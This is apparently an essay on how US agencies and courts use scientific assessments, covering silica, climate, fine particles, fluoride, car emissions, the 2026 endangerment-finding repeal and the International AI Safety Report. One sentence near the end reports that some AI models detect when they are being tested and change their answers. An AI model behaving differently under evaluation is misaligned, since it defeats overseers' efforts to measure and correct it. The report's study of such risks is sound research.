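OSHA's risk estimates for silicosis, an incurable lung disease, came from five studies and ranged from 60 to 773 cases per 1,000 workers at the old limit. The court acknowledged that OSHA's attempt to reconcile the studies was "not airtight", but even the lowest estimate was far above one in a thousand. The uncertainty weakened OSHA's case less than it had in the formaldehyde case, where the range started at zero, because every estimate in OSHA's range supported the same decision. OSHA may also have benefited from being outside the Fifth Circuit, which takes a stricter view of substantial evidence.

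OSHA also had the advantage that its rule didn't depend on every one of its health findings. Its evidence on kidney disease came from a single pooled study, and the court hinted that a rule based on that alone might have failed, but the findings on silicosis and lung cancer were enough to support the rule. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had conceded that its ban needed both the cancer finding and the irritation finding, so the whole ban failed when the court rejected one of them.

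OSHA assessed feasibility job by job and found the limit achievable in 87 of 90 job categories in general industry and 19 of 23 construction tasks. It gave hydraulic fracturing companies five years to comply because their equipment was still under development. A contractor supplied some of the cost figures, and industry complained that OSHA relied on it too much. The D.C. Circuit asked whether OSHA had failed to "confront personally the essential evidence and arguments" and found no sign that it had. The court's question is a useful test for an agency's reliance on any outsider, including a scientific panel.

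### A checklist for agencies

An agency that wants to use an assessment can compare it with the links that were missing in these cases:

| Link | What an assessment can often supply | What the agency must add | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Evidence that something can cause harm, and by what mechanism | That the statute covers this kind of harm | Not the main problem in any of the cases |
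| Size of the risk | Studies to estimate from, sometimes an estimate | How likely and how serious the harm is at present exposures | Benzene, bismuth telluride, foam |
| Who causes it | A list of known sources | How much comes from the product or activity under regulation | Foam, where the measurements came mostly from homes with complaints |
| Why this limit | Levels at which studies found harm | Why it chose this number over a higher or lower one | Bismuth telluride |
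| Feasibility | Usually little | Whether each affected industry can comply and afford to | Perchloroethylene |

Some statutes require fewer links than others. The EPA, for example, could make its climate finding without setting a limit or analyzing feasibility. To ban a product under its statute, however, the Commission had to weigh the likelihood and severity of injuries against the harm the ban would do to manufacturers and consumers.

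The division of work in the table isn't fixed either. A panel can estimate the size of a risk if someone asks it to and provides exposure data. The solvent agency could commission the National Academies to estimate liver damage at 1, 2 and 5 parts per million among workers with typical careers. The agency would still have to visit the factories to find out what workers breathe and what better ventilation would cost.

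## What happens when the assessment hedges or its authors disagree?

Panels usually qualify their conclusions, and sometimes their members disagree. The D.C. Circuit held that some uncertainty was not enough to overturn the EPA's 2009 climate finding. In 2003, the EPA had quoted a panel's doubts to explain why it would not regulate greenhouse gases.

### One report, two readings

In October 1999, 19 private organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency asked for comments and received about 50,000. Meanwhile, the White House asked the National Research Council which parts of climate science were most and least certain. The Council answered in 2001 with *Climate Change Science: An Analysis of Some Key Questions*.

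On the first page of its report, the Council's committee wrote that greenhouse gases were building up because of human activities and causing temperatures to rise. On page 17 it wrote that the link between those gases and the climate changes of the twentieth century "cannot be unequivocally established", because the climate also varies naturally and nobody knew exactly how much. The warming was large compared with the natural swings in climate models, which suggested a human cause, but the models might have underestimated those swings.

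The two passages are compatible, because a scientist can be fairly sure of something before it is unequivocal. An agency that waited for the IPCC to call human influence on the climate "unequivocal" would have waited 20 years, until 2021.

The EPA denied the petition in September 2003. It argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and that doing so would be unwise "at this time" even if it had the power. On the second point, it accepted the Council's report as an "objective and independent assessment of the relevant science" and quoted its hedges at length: the cause of the warming was not unequivocal, estimates of future warming were "tentative", and the effects on health were "poorly understood". The EPA also gave policy reasons, including a concern that limits on American cars would weaken efforts to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions.

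The committee wrote that its estimates of warming might need adjusting "either upward or downward". Warming could therefore be worse than estimated, so this uncertainty isn't much of an argument for waiting.

Twelve states sued, along with cities and environmental groups, and each of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel wrote an opinion. Randolph (2005), in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, sided with the EPA. He repeated the hedges and added another example from the report, that temperatures fell between 1946 and 1975 even though carbon dioxide rose steadily during the twentieth century. He also thought the Administrator could weigh policy as well as science in deciding whether to regulate. Judge Sentelle thought the challengers had no right to sue, but joined Randolph in the result.

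Judge Tatel dissented, relying on the same report. He reprinted its entire section on the consequences of warming because neither the EPA nor Randolph had acknowledged it. The committee expected less snow in the West, more heat stress in cities, greater damage on the coasts (where 53% of Americans lived) and disruption to many ecosystems. It also thought that extra carbon dioxide would probably help farms and forests in the near term, and that the direct cost to the national economy would be modest.

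Tatel argued mainly from the text of the Clean Air Act, which he wrote "nowhere calls for proof". The Administrator must judge whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, and the Act defines welfare to include effects on crops, weather and climate. Tatel agreed that an Administrator who needs more research to make that judgment may wait for it. But he doubted that anyone who accepted the Council's report could credibly claim to need more.

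### Residual and profound uncertainty

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Tatel, five votes to four, in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Justice Stevens wrote that the EPA could refuse to act only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. He considered diplomacy with developing countries irrelevant to that question.

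Stevens then wrote that if the uncertainty is "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", the agency may decline to make one, but it "must say so". A preference not to regulate because of "some residual uncertainty" is irrelevant, he wrote.

Suppose the solvent panel finds that the chemical probably damages the liver, but can't rule out alcohol as the cause of some cases. That doubt is residual, because the agency can still judge whether the solvent is dangerous. If the only study covered nine workers, five of them heavy drinkers, the agency might be unable to tell.

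Justice Scalia, dissenting with three others, answered that the EPA had already explained "at great length" that the science was too uncertain. He quoted more than a page of the 2003 decision and wrote that he could not conceive of what else the Court wanted. Stevens replied that the EPA had expressed only residual uncertainty. The agency had listed its doubts and concluded that standards would not be "effective or appropriate" at that time, a conclusion about policy. It had never concluded that the doubts prevented it from judging whether greenhouse gases were dangerous.

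Scalia has a point, since the EPA could easily have added the missing sentence. But the agency would then have had to defend it, and the report it had praised as objective attributed the warming to human activities on page 1. The majority also used the government's own assessment of the science against the EPA in finding that warming threatened enough harm for Massachusetts to sue.

The Court gave no test for distinguishing residual doubt from profound doubt. The line seems to depend on what the agency has to decide. The standard "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" allows a great deal of doubt, more than the significant-risk test from the Benzene case does. Under a law that required proof of cause, the hedge on page 17 might have been a good reason not to regulate.

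The justices told the EPA to base its reasons on the statute, but did not order it to find that greenhouse gases are dangerous. The agency made that finding two years later, under a new president. By then it could quote the IPCC's "very likely" instead of the hedge on page 17.

### A committee that could not agree on 12

The Council's committee agreed on its wording in 2001, but the EPA's air quality advisers disagreed in 2020 about whether the national limit for fine particles was strict enough. These particles are small enough to breathe deep into the lungs, and *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) lists heart attacks and aggravated asthma among the problems linked to particle pollution.

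The Clean Air Act requires the EPA Administrator to set the limit at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA staff write a synthesis of the research. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, an independent council of experts, then reviews the science and the existing limit and recommends any changes. The Administrator decides, but must explain any important departure from the committee's recommendations.

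In 2020 the limit was an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Some committee members wanted to keep it, because they saw substantial uncertainty in the evidence linking the particles to deaths and serious illness. Others wanted a lower limit, citing studies that found such links where the average was already below 12, and studies that still found them after excluding exposures above 12.

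The Administrator kept the limit at 12. Each main study had reported the average concentration its subjects breathed, and he noted that the limit was already below the mean of those averages, 13.5.

Several groups sued over that decision, but the court put their case on hold at the EPA's request, and it remained on hold for more than five years. No court has therefore ruled on whether the Administrator could side with the more doubtful members. He probably could have, if he had dealt properly with the studies that found harm below 12, because it is hard to call either view irrational when qualified people disagree about the evidence.

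In 2021, under a new administration, the EPA reopened the question because of newer studies. The committee, which by then had mostly new members, reviewed the evidence again. The EPA published its new rule in March 2024.

| Question | Committee, first review | Committee, second review | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 12 low enough? | Split | Unanimous: no | Yes in 2020, no in 2024 |
| What should replace it? | No agreed change | Majority 8–10, minority 10–11 | 9 |

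### Why 9 survived

Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit in the D.C. Circuit. The presidency changed hands again after the judges heard argument, and in November 2025 the EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule. On June 26, 2026, the judges unanimously upheld the limit of 9 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

The EPA's change of sides mattered less than one might expect. Its new arguments concerned its legal authority and its failure to consider costs, and the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when setting these limits. The judges reviewed the scientific reasons the Administrator had given in 2024 and deferred to the judgment behind them, even though the agency's current leaders no longer wanted the rule.

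The committee's agreement helped the EPA with one part of the case, explaining why it had changed its mind in four years. The Administrator cited new studies, a different weighing of the old ones, and the committee's unanimous advice that 12 was too high. The D.C. Circuit accepted this explanation.

The committee's conclusion may have changed because its membership did. The court noted that two people had served on both committees, and that one of them had supported 12 the first time and rejected it the second time because of the newer evidence. That is only one person, but the change of view is a better sign that the newer evidence mattered than the votes of the new members, who might have rejected 12 in the first review too.

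However, the Administrator could not derive the number 9 from the unanimous vote. The majority's range and the minority's overlapped only at 10, and industry asked why the Administrator had not chosen that. Industry could also cite the EPA's own statement that a limit 15–18% above the average in a study would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For the study with the lowest average, 9.3, that gives a limit of about 10.7 to 11.

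The Administrator set the limit a little below 9.3 because he wanted people in the most polluted places, not just the average resident, to breathe air cleaner than the air in the studies. The court had upheld this method several times before, and the challengers did not claim that he had overlooked an important study. The judges added that the record allowed other choices, so they might well have upheld a limit of 10 too.

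*Kentucky* is therefore weak authority for the idea that an agency wins if it follows a panel's majority. The majority's range included 8 and 10 as well as 9, so the Administrator still had to choose. He won because Congress had left the choice to his "judgment" and he had explained it. The range did help him a little, since it is hard to call a number implausible when most of the expert committee would accept it.

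The challengers also objected that the EPA had only supplemented its 2019 synthesis with newer studies instead of repeating the full review. The court held that the Act requires a "thorough review" every five years but not for a revision in between. Vargas expects the ruling to help the EPA respond to new science more quickly. It's a useful precedent for an agency that relies on a slow panel, though it depends on the wording of one statute.

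The case may not be over, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the Supreme Court in *Cert. Petition Chamber v. EPA* to reconsider both the bar on considering costs and the EPA's power to revise the limit between reviews.

### The fluoride trial

The judges in the climate and air cases only had to decide whether the EPA's reasoning was good enough, but Judge Edward Chen, in a federal trial court in California, had to decide for himself what a hedged review proved.

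Many American towns add fluoride to drinking water, at about 0.7 milligrams per litre, to protect teeth. In 2016 Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, and others petitioned the EPA to ban the practice under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA refused, and they sued. The Act provides a trial for petitions of this kind, so Judge Chen heard witnesses and did not have to defer to the EPA. The challengers had to show that fluoridation more likely than not posed an "unreasonable risk".

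In September 2024 Chen ruled that they had shown it. He relied partly on a review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, which had concluded with "moderate confidence" that fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre are linked to lower IQ in children. According to Courthouse News, Chen wrote that his finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health", but that the risk was large enough to require the EPA to respond.

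A finding about levels above 1.5 doesn't show what happens at 0.7. But 0.7 is nearly half of 1.5, and even a safety factor of 10 would lower the limit to 0.15. Chen had to decide which point was stronger. In an ordinary challenge to a rule, he would have asked only whether the EPA's answer was reasonable, and the agency might have won with either answer. His ruling is therefore poor evidence that "moderate confidence" obliges an agency to act.

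It is also no longer in force. The Ninth Circuit threw it out on 21 May 2026, in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), because of how Chen had obtained the review. The two sides had agreed not to use the review at the first trial, but Chen put the case on hold for a year and a half, partly to wait for the final version. Both sides then asked him to decide on the evidence from the first trial, but he insisted on seeing the review and held a second trial.

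American judges are supposed to leave the choice of evidence mainly to the parties, and the Ninth Circuit held that Chen had taken control of the case from them. He must now decide it "based solely on the first trial record", which excludes the review.

Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026) report in *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* that the EPA had appealed on legal grounds. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, the appeals court did not decide whether 0.7 milligrams is an unreasonable risk. The EPA is now preparing its own assessment of fluoride's toxicity under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act.

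Chen had to rule on the water that millions of people drink, and he understandably wanted to see the most thorough review available. An agency in his position could have waited for the review, put it in the record and asked for comments. A rulemaking is therefore better suited than a trial to using a new assessment, at least when neither side in the trial wants it.

### Writing a rule on a divided panel

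Suppose nine of the solvent panel's twelve members conclude, with medium confidence, that the solvent damages the liver above 2 parts per million. The other three find the evidence convincing only above 10 parts per million, because many of the workers in the studies also drank heavily. The agency still wants to set the limit at 1 part per million.

The agency can write that most members of the panel found damage at 2 parts per million with medium confidence. It should not write that the panel "established" damage at that level, because a court could set aside the rule under *State Farm* for overstating the finding. Including the qualifications does little to weaken the agency's case if the statute is precautionary, and an opponent would quote them in court anyway.

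The agency also has to answer the three dissenters, even if nobody from industry repeats their argument. It might point to two studies that excluded heavy drinkers and still found damage. Citing the count of nine to three would not be an answer, because a judge can't tell from it whether the three are right about alcohol. The agency can't present the limit of 1 as the panel's number either. Like the Administrator who chose 9, it needs its own reason for going lower.

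How much certainty the agency needs depends on the statute. If the law covers chemicals that "may reasonably be anticipated" to cause harm, medium confidence from most of a qualified panel would probably be enough. Under a significant-risk test, the dissenters' point about alcohol matters more, because it could greatly reduce the agency's estimate of the risk.

An agency that would rather wait can cite the same dissent. After *Massachusetts*, though, it has to conclude that the doubts prevent it from making the judgment the statute requires, not just list them. It also has to explain why the nine members who did reach a conclusion have not changed its mind. Its explanation would be more convincing if it also named the study that would settle the question and arranged for someone to do it.

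## Can an agency ignore an assessment or commission a rival one?

An agency may disagree with an expert panel, even one that Congress told it to consult, but it has to explain why. The EPA lost a case about car exhaust in 1973 because it had departed from a National Academy of Sciences study without adequately explaining why. In 2025 it proposed to repeal its climate finding, relying partly on a new report by five scientists who disputed the mainstream assessments. In the final rule, issued in February 2026, it dropped that report and relied mainly on its interpretation of the Clean Air Act.

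### Would the 1975 cars pass?

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from their 1975 models by at least 90% from the levels allowed in 1970. It wasn't clear that they could. Congress therefore let them apply to the EPA for a one-year delay, and told the Academy to study whether the technology would be ready. The EPA could grant the delay only if the companies showed that the technology was not available and the Academy's study and other information did not indicate that it was. (The companies also had to have acted in good faith, and the delay had to be essential to the public interest.)

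The Academy reported in January 1972 that the technology "is not available at this time", though it thought the larger manufacturers might still succeed under certain conditions, such as replacing worn catalysts. Five companies applied for the delay, and the EPA refused them all in May.

The EPA had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. The EPA therefore predicted a car's later emissions by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5. For Ford, the EPA used average factors of about 0.8, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car got older.

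The choice of factor could decide whether a car passed. A car that emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.75 at 50,000 miles by the Academy's factor, which exceeds the limit of 0.41. By the EPA's factor it would emit 0.24 and pass.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case in December 1972 and the next day ordered the EPA to explain any disagreement with the Academy. The EPA replied that the Academy's findings were generally consistent with its own decision, a claim that was hard to reconcile with the Academy's conclusion. Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, wrote for the court that the EPA was "not necessarily bound" by the Academy's approach, particularly on law and policy. But the EPA could not alter the Academy's assumptions to reach a different conclusion unless it explained why it trusted the result. Newer research might have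 been one reason to trust it.

The court sent the case back and gave the EPA 60 days to decide again. The agency then granted the delay, with interim limits.

*International Harvester* is strong authority when Congress has named the panel, and somewhat weaker authority otherwise. The stakes also influenced the court. The Academy had estimated that a year's delay would add little pollution, whereas a wrong prediction by the EPA could have badly disrupted an industry on which about one American job in seven depended.

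Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but not with how the court reached it. He wrote that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to judge the EPA's statistics. He would have required the agency to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided. The EPA had published its technical appendix more than two months after its decision, and even Leventhal thought the lack of comment on it had "serious implications for the court". A very similar complaint is now before the D.C. Circuit in the climate case.

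### When the reasons must be in writing

An agency that departs from an assessment without comment will usually be vulnerable to challenge under *State Farm*, because it has ignored relevant evidence. Some statutes require more. For many EPA rules, the Clean Air Act requires the proposal itself to set out any relevant findings of the National Academy and the EPA's air-quality committee, and to explain any important difference from them.

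An agency that wants to reverse its own rule must also give a more detailed justification if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Court did not require the agency to show that the new policy is better than the old one.

To reverse its 2009 climate finding on scientific grounds, the EPA would therefore have had to explain why its earlier reading of the assessments was wrong, or what had changed since.

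### The Energy Department's five scientists

President Trump ordered a review of the finding on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That spring Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled the Climate Working Group. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that Wright picked its five members himself, shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. The group finished a draft on 27 May and completed its report, which questioned how severe global warming would be, on 23 July. The EPA signed its proposal to repeal the finding six days later.

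The proposal contained several legal arguments and, as an alternative, a scientific one. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA relied on the group's report in proposing that the science was too uncertain to support the 2009 finding. The EPA also proposed that many of the predictions behind the finding had been too pessimistic.

The National Academies answered in September 2025, during the comment period, with *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*, a review they had started and paid for themselves. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since strengthened.

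An agency can reasonably ask critics for a report, because mainstream panels can be wrong and a few informed opponents may notice a weak argument that a large committee has stopped questioning. But a group of critics only can't show how many other experts share its view. The agency can cite the report for its arguments, but must then defend each one against the assessments that reached the opposite conclusion.

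### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Energy Department had also set up the group illegally. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, as The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda* explains. An agency that sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it must file a charter and choose members with a fair balance of viewpoints. It must normally announce the meetings, open them to the public and make the committee's papers available. It must also keep the official who appointed the members from improperly influencing their advice.

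The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The government argued that the Act did not apply because the group met only to "exchange facts or information", which the rules allow. Judge William Young of the federal trial court in Massachusetts rejected that argument in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). The department had meanwhile dissolved the group. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* reports that, by the end, the government argued only that the case no longer mattered and did not address the alleged violations.

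On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the department had violated the Act's requirements on open meetings, open records and fair balance. The ruling had little practical effect. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he considered the plaintiffs' injury remedied once the department had released the group's records, and he dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence that it had violated the Act. He did not decide whether the group's report was right about the climate.

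Congress exempted the National Academies from the Act's ordinary rules in 1997, after an appeals court held that year that the Act covered one of their committees. But an agency may use the advice of an Academy committee it has commissioned only if the Academies publish the proposed members' names for comment, seek a balanced membership, avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and open the committee's evidence-gathering meetings to the public. The agency may not manage or control the committee.

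An Academy committee can therefore deliberate in private, as the Climate Working Group did. Unlike with that group, outsiders can see in advance who will serve, and the agency's head can't simply appoint five people who agree with him.

### Why the EPA dropped the report

The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February, states in a footnote that the agency is not relying on the Energy Department's report "for any aspect of this final action". The EPA explained that some commenters had raised concerns about the report and that, having decided it had no legal power to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, it no longer needed to settle the science. The Administrator, Lee Zeldin, "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, but the repeal does not rest on those concerns, so under *Chenery* the EPA's lawyers can't use them to defend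 it in court.

The main legal arguments were:

- "Air pollution" in the relevant section means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so it doesn't cover a gas that warms the whole planet.
- The EPA may not find danger first and write the emission limits later, as it did in 2009. Nor may it separate the danger from the cars' own contribution by counting foreign emissions.
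- Congress must speak clearly before an agency can decide a question of great economic and political importance. (Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine.) It never clearly told the EPA to decide how the country should respond to climate change.

These arguments made it much easier for the EPA to deal with the assessments. When commenters cited the IPCC's sixth assessment, the latest National Climate Assessment and the Academies' new review, the EPA summarised their comments and replied that it lacked the authority to resolve the issues. Some commenters also complained that the proposal had left out the discussion of the Academies' findings that the Clean Air Act requires. The EPA answered that Zeldin could not have considered in July a report published in September, that the Academies' earlier climate findings duplicated those of the IPCC and the US programme, and that none of this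 was pertinent to a question of law.

That answer is fairly strong if the EPA is right about the law, but if the agency is wrong, the repeal has no scientific argument to support it.

Basing the repeal on law could also make it last longer. A later Administrator could reverse a repeal based on science by reading the evidence differently. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out that if the courts agree that the Act doesn't let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases, future administrations could not use it to do so. But since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to the EPA's reading of a statute, whereas they might have deferred to its view of the science.

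The head of the solvent agency would face the same choice in trying to abolish the limit of 1 part per million. The agency could argue that the solvent is harmless at 5 parts per million, but it would then have to explain what the panel got wrong and answer everyone who defends the panel. Or it could argue that "workers' health" in the statute covers only injuries that appear during a shift, not diseases that take years to develop. A court might well reject that reading, but the panel's report would have little bearing on the dispute.

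An assessment is hard for an agency to contradict, and in the EPA's case this was probably enough to make the agency look for other grounds. An assessment can't protect a rule from a new interpretation of what the statute allows, though clearer wording in the statute might.

### Is the new reading right?

The challengers' best argument rests on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 decision that sent the question of whether greenhouse gases are dangerous back to the EPA. Commenters added that Congress has known about the ruling for nearly 20 years, has not overturned it, and has passed other laws that treat greenhouse gases as pollutants. They also argued that abolishing the whole programme is itself a major question.

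The EPA replies that *Massachusetts* settled only what counts as an "air pollutant", not what counts as "air pollution" or when the agency may act against it. It points to later cases in which the Supreme Court rejected climate rules for power plants and other industrial sites, and to a climate bill that failed in Congress around 2009. The EPA also argues that an agency that gives up a power isn't claiming a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, a report on the finding and its repeal, notes that Congress has funded climate research since the late 1970s but did not direct agencies to issue rules reducing greenhouse gases.

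The challengers seem to have the stronger argument. It would have been odd for the Court to order the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases are dangerous if the Act did not allow the EPA to find that they are. But all five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the Court, and its more recent decisions on climate rules have mostly been in line with the EPA's current position.

### Three hundredths of a degree

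The EPA's other argument is that limiting greenhouse gas emissions from American cars and trucks is futile. It ran two climate models to estimate the effect of eliminating those emissions entirely. It also gave rough figures for halving them, which it considered closer to what its rules could achieve.

| Cut in US vehicle emissions | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 | Sea-level rise avoided by 2100 |
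|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.013°C | 0.037°C | 1.4 cm |
| Half | 0.007°C | 0.019°C | 0.7 cm |

The same models project 1.28°C of further warming between 2027 and 2100, so American vehicles would account for about 3% of it. The EPA called these effects too small to matter legally, comparing them with the error in measuring the global temperature, roughly 0.05°C in a year. It concluded that the emissions do not "contribute" to dangerous pollution as the Act uses the word. It also argued that, even if they did, imposing enormous costs for so little benefit would be unreasonable.

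The comparison with measurement error is not very persuasive. Nobody could measure the effect of one country's cars on global temperature, but that doesn't make the effect zero. Suppose 30 workshops share a ventilation system and each adds about 3% of the solvent in the air. No single workshop makes a measurable difference to anyone's liver, but exempting all 30 for that reason would leave the air as it was. The EPA reasoned this way in 2009, when it wrote that all contributors "must do their part". The Supreme Court also observed in *Massachusetts*, when explaining why the state could sue, that agencies rarely solve massive problems all at once.

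The EPA's reply is stronger as a legal argument than as a scientific one. The agency argues that Congress wrote this section for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, where cleaner American cars improve American air whatever other countries do. On this view, a problem that can be solved only if countries act together is for Congress to address. The dispute is then again about what the statute means.

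All this did little to discredit the assessments. Someone could accept everything in the IPCC's reports and still make the futility argument. The EPA assumed for the sake of argument that the mainstream models were valid, and cited a 2017 National Academies report that had endorsed one of them.

The dispute in court has so far been about procedure. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, quotes a July motion from the challengers. They say that the EPA based the futility argument in its proposal on the Energy Department's report, but that the final rule relied instead on a new analysis with "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs", which nobody outside the agency could comment on before the rule came out. The EPA answers that it had asked for comments on whether the limits achieve anything, that commenters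 submitted their own modelling, and that it ran its models to check theirs and got similar results.

The challengers have a good point under *Portland Cement*. Comments might also have caught some mistakes. In one passage, the EPA gives 0.013°C as the effect by 2100, but that is its figure for 2050. Correcting this would not change the conclusion, since the 2100 figure of 0.037°C is still less than 0.05°C. The EPA has also said that each of its legal grounds is enough to support the repeal, even if the court rejects the futility argument entirely.

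### The case in the D.C. Circuit

The lawsuits began on the day the repeal was published. Seventeen health and environmental organisations brought the main case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). A trade association for electric transport, 18 young people, and a group of 24 states and a dozen cities and counties filed their own suits. Twenty-five states have asked to join the main case on the EPA's side (*Motion of States of West Virginia, Kentucky, and 23 Other States*). The repeal took effect on 20 April.

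In April the challengers also petitioned the EPA to reopen the rule for comments on the new modelling, and asked the court to delay the main written arguments until the agency had answered. The court said in its order of 22 April that it would ask for proposals on the timing of those arguments only after it had dealt with preliminary motions (quoted in Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). According to the Climate Litigation Database, one of these is a motion to complete the rulemaking record. The EPA opposed it in June. On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to suspend the case for 30 days.

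*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), from the blog Watts Up With That?, reported that by mid-August the court had still set no timetable for the main arguments. The blog is hostile to climate regulation and blames the challengers for the delay. The delay makes a ruling on whether the repeal is lawful unlikely before 2027, and the Supreme Court may then have to decide the question.

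### Leaving the IPCC

On 7 January 2026, six weeks before the EPA published the repeal, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. Any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization can take part in the IPCC, so withdrawal mostly means the government stops sending delegates and money. American scientists can still become authors because observer organisations can nominate them.

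The US withdrawal from the IPCC does little to reduce the value of the panel's reports as evidence. The D.C. Circuit's 2012 ruling depended on the EPA's own scrutiny of the reports, which an agency can carry out whether or not the country is a member. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to use the best available data, whoever produced it. American officials also took part in approving the summaries of the 2021 and 2022 reports, which predate the withdrawal. Even the EPA's futility modelling used IPCC ranges for some uncertain quantities.

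Later IPCC reports may be slightly less persuasive as evidence. In 2009 the EPA cited the US government's review and acceptance of the assessments as one reason to trust them, and a future Administrator could not say that about a volume approved without American delegates. Opponents would also find it easier to call the IPCC a foreign body, as Texas and Virginia did in 2011, although that argument failed then.

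The larger effect of leaving the IPCC will probably be on who cites its reports. An administration that has left is unlikely to base a rule on them, but a state, a company or a campaign group can still submit an IPCC chapter as a comment on a proposed rule. If the chapter bears on a factual claim the rule depends on, the agency will have to answer it.

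## What does the International AI Safety Report find, and how firmly?

An agency that wanted to regulate the most capable AI systems could cite the International AI Safety Report, a much younger series than the IPCC's. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The risks in the second edition range from chatbots inventing court cases to humans losing control of AI. The evidence for these risks is very uneven, and the report mostly acknowledges this.

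### From Bletchley to the second edition

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there wanted a shared account of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), came out on 29 January 2025. Britain agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find the report a long-term home (UK government, 2025).

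Within a year the team had decided that an annual report was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They published a "Key Update" on 15 October 2025, warning that some models can detect when they are being tested and change their answers. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), published on 25 November, describes how developers had begun to layer safeguards so that the failure of one matters less.

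The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

Bengio and colleagues chose this focus because of what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence of harm takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues think the dilemma is worst where there is the least scientific evidence, so they concentrate there. This is a sensible way to help a minister, but it means that the 2026 edition deals mostly with questions where its evidence is weakest.

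### Who has the last word?

A little over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Three groups then reviewed a combined draft: an advisory panel of nominees from governments and international organisations, senior academic advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

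The "over 100 independent experts" in the executive summary are therefore mostly advisers, not writers. Some of them are also less independent than that phrase suggests. In July 2025 the advisory panel included France's national coordinator for AI, an adviser in the European AI Office and Sony's chief technology officer, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. These affiliations matter less than they would at IARC, because the panel can comment on the text but can't decide what goes into it.

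The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair, Yoshua Bengio, final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. The chair tries to bring the panel to a consensus and settles the matter if that fails. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The sections on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control contain no such note. The UK government wrote these rules for the first report, but the 2026 edition also gives the chair "ultimate responsibility".

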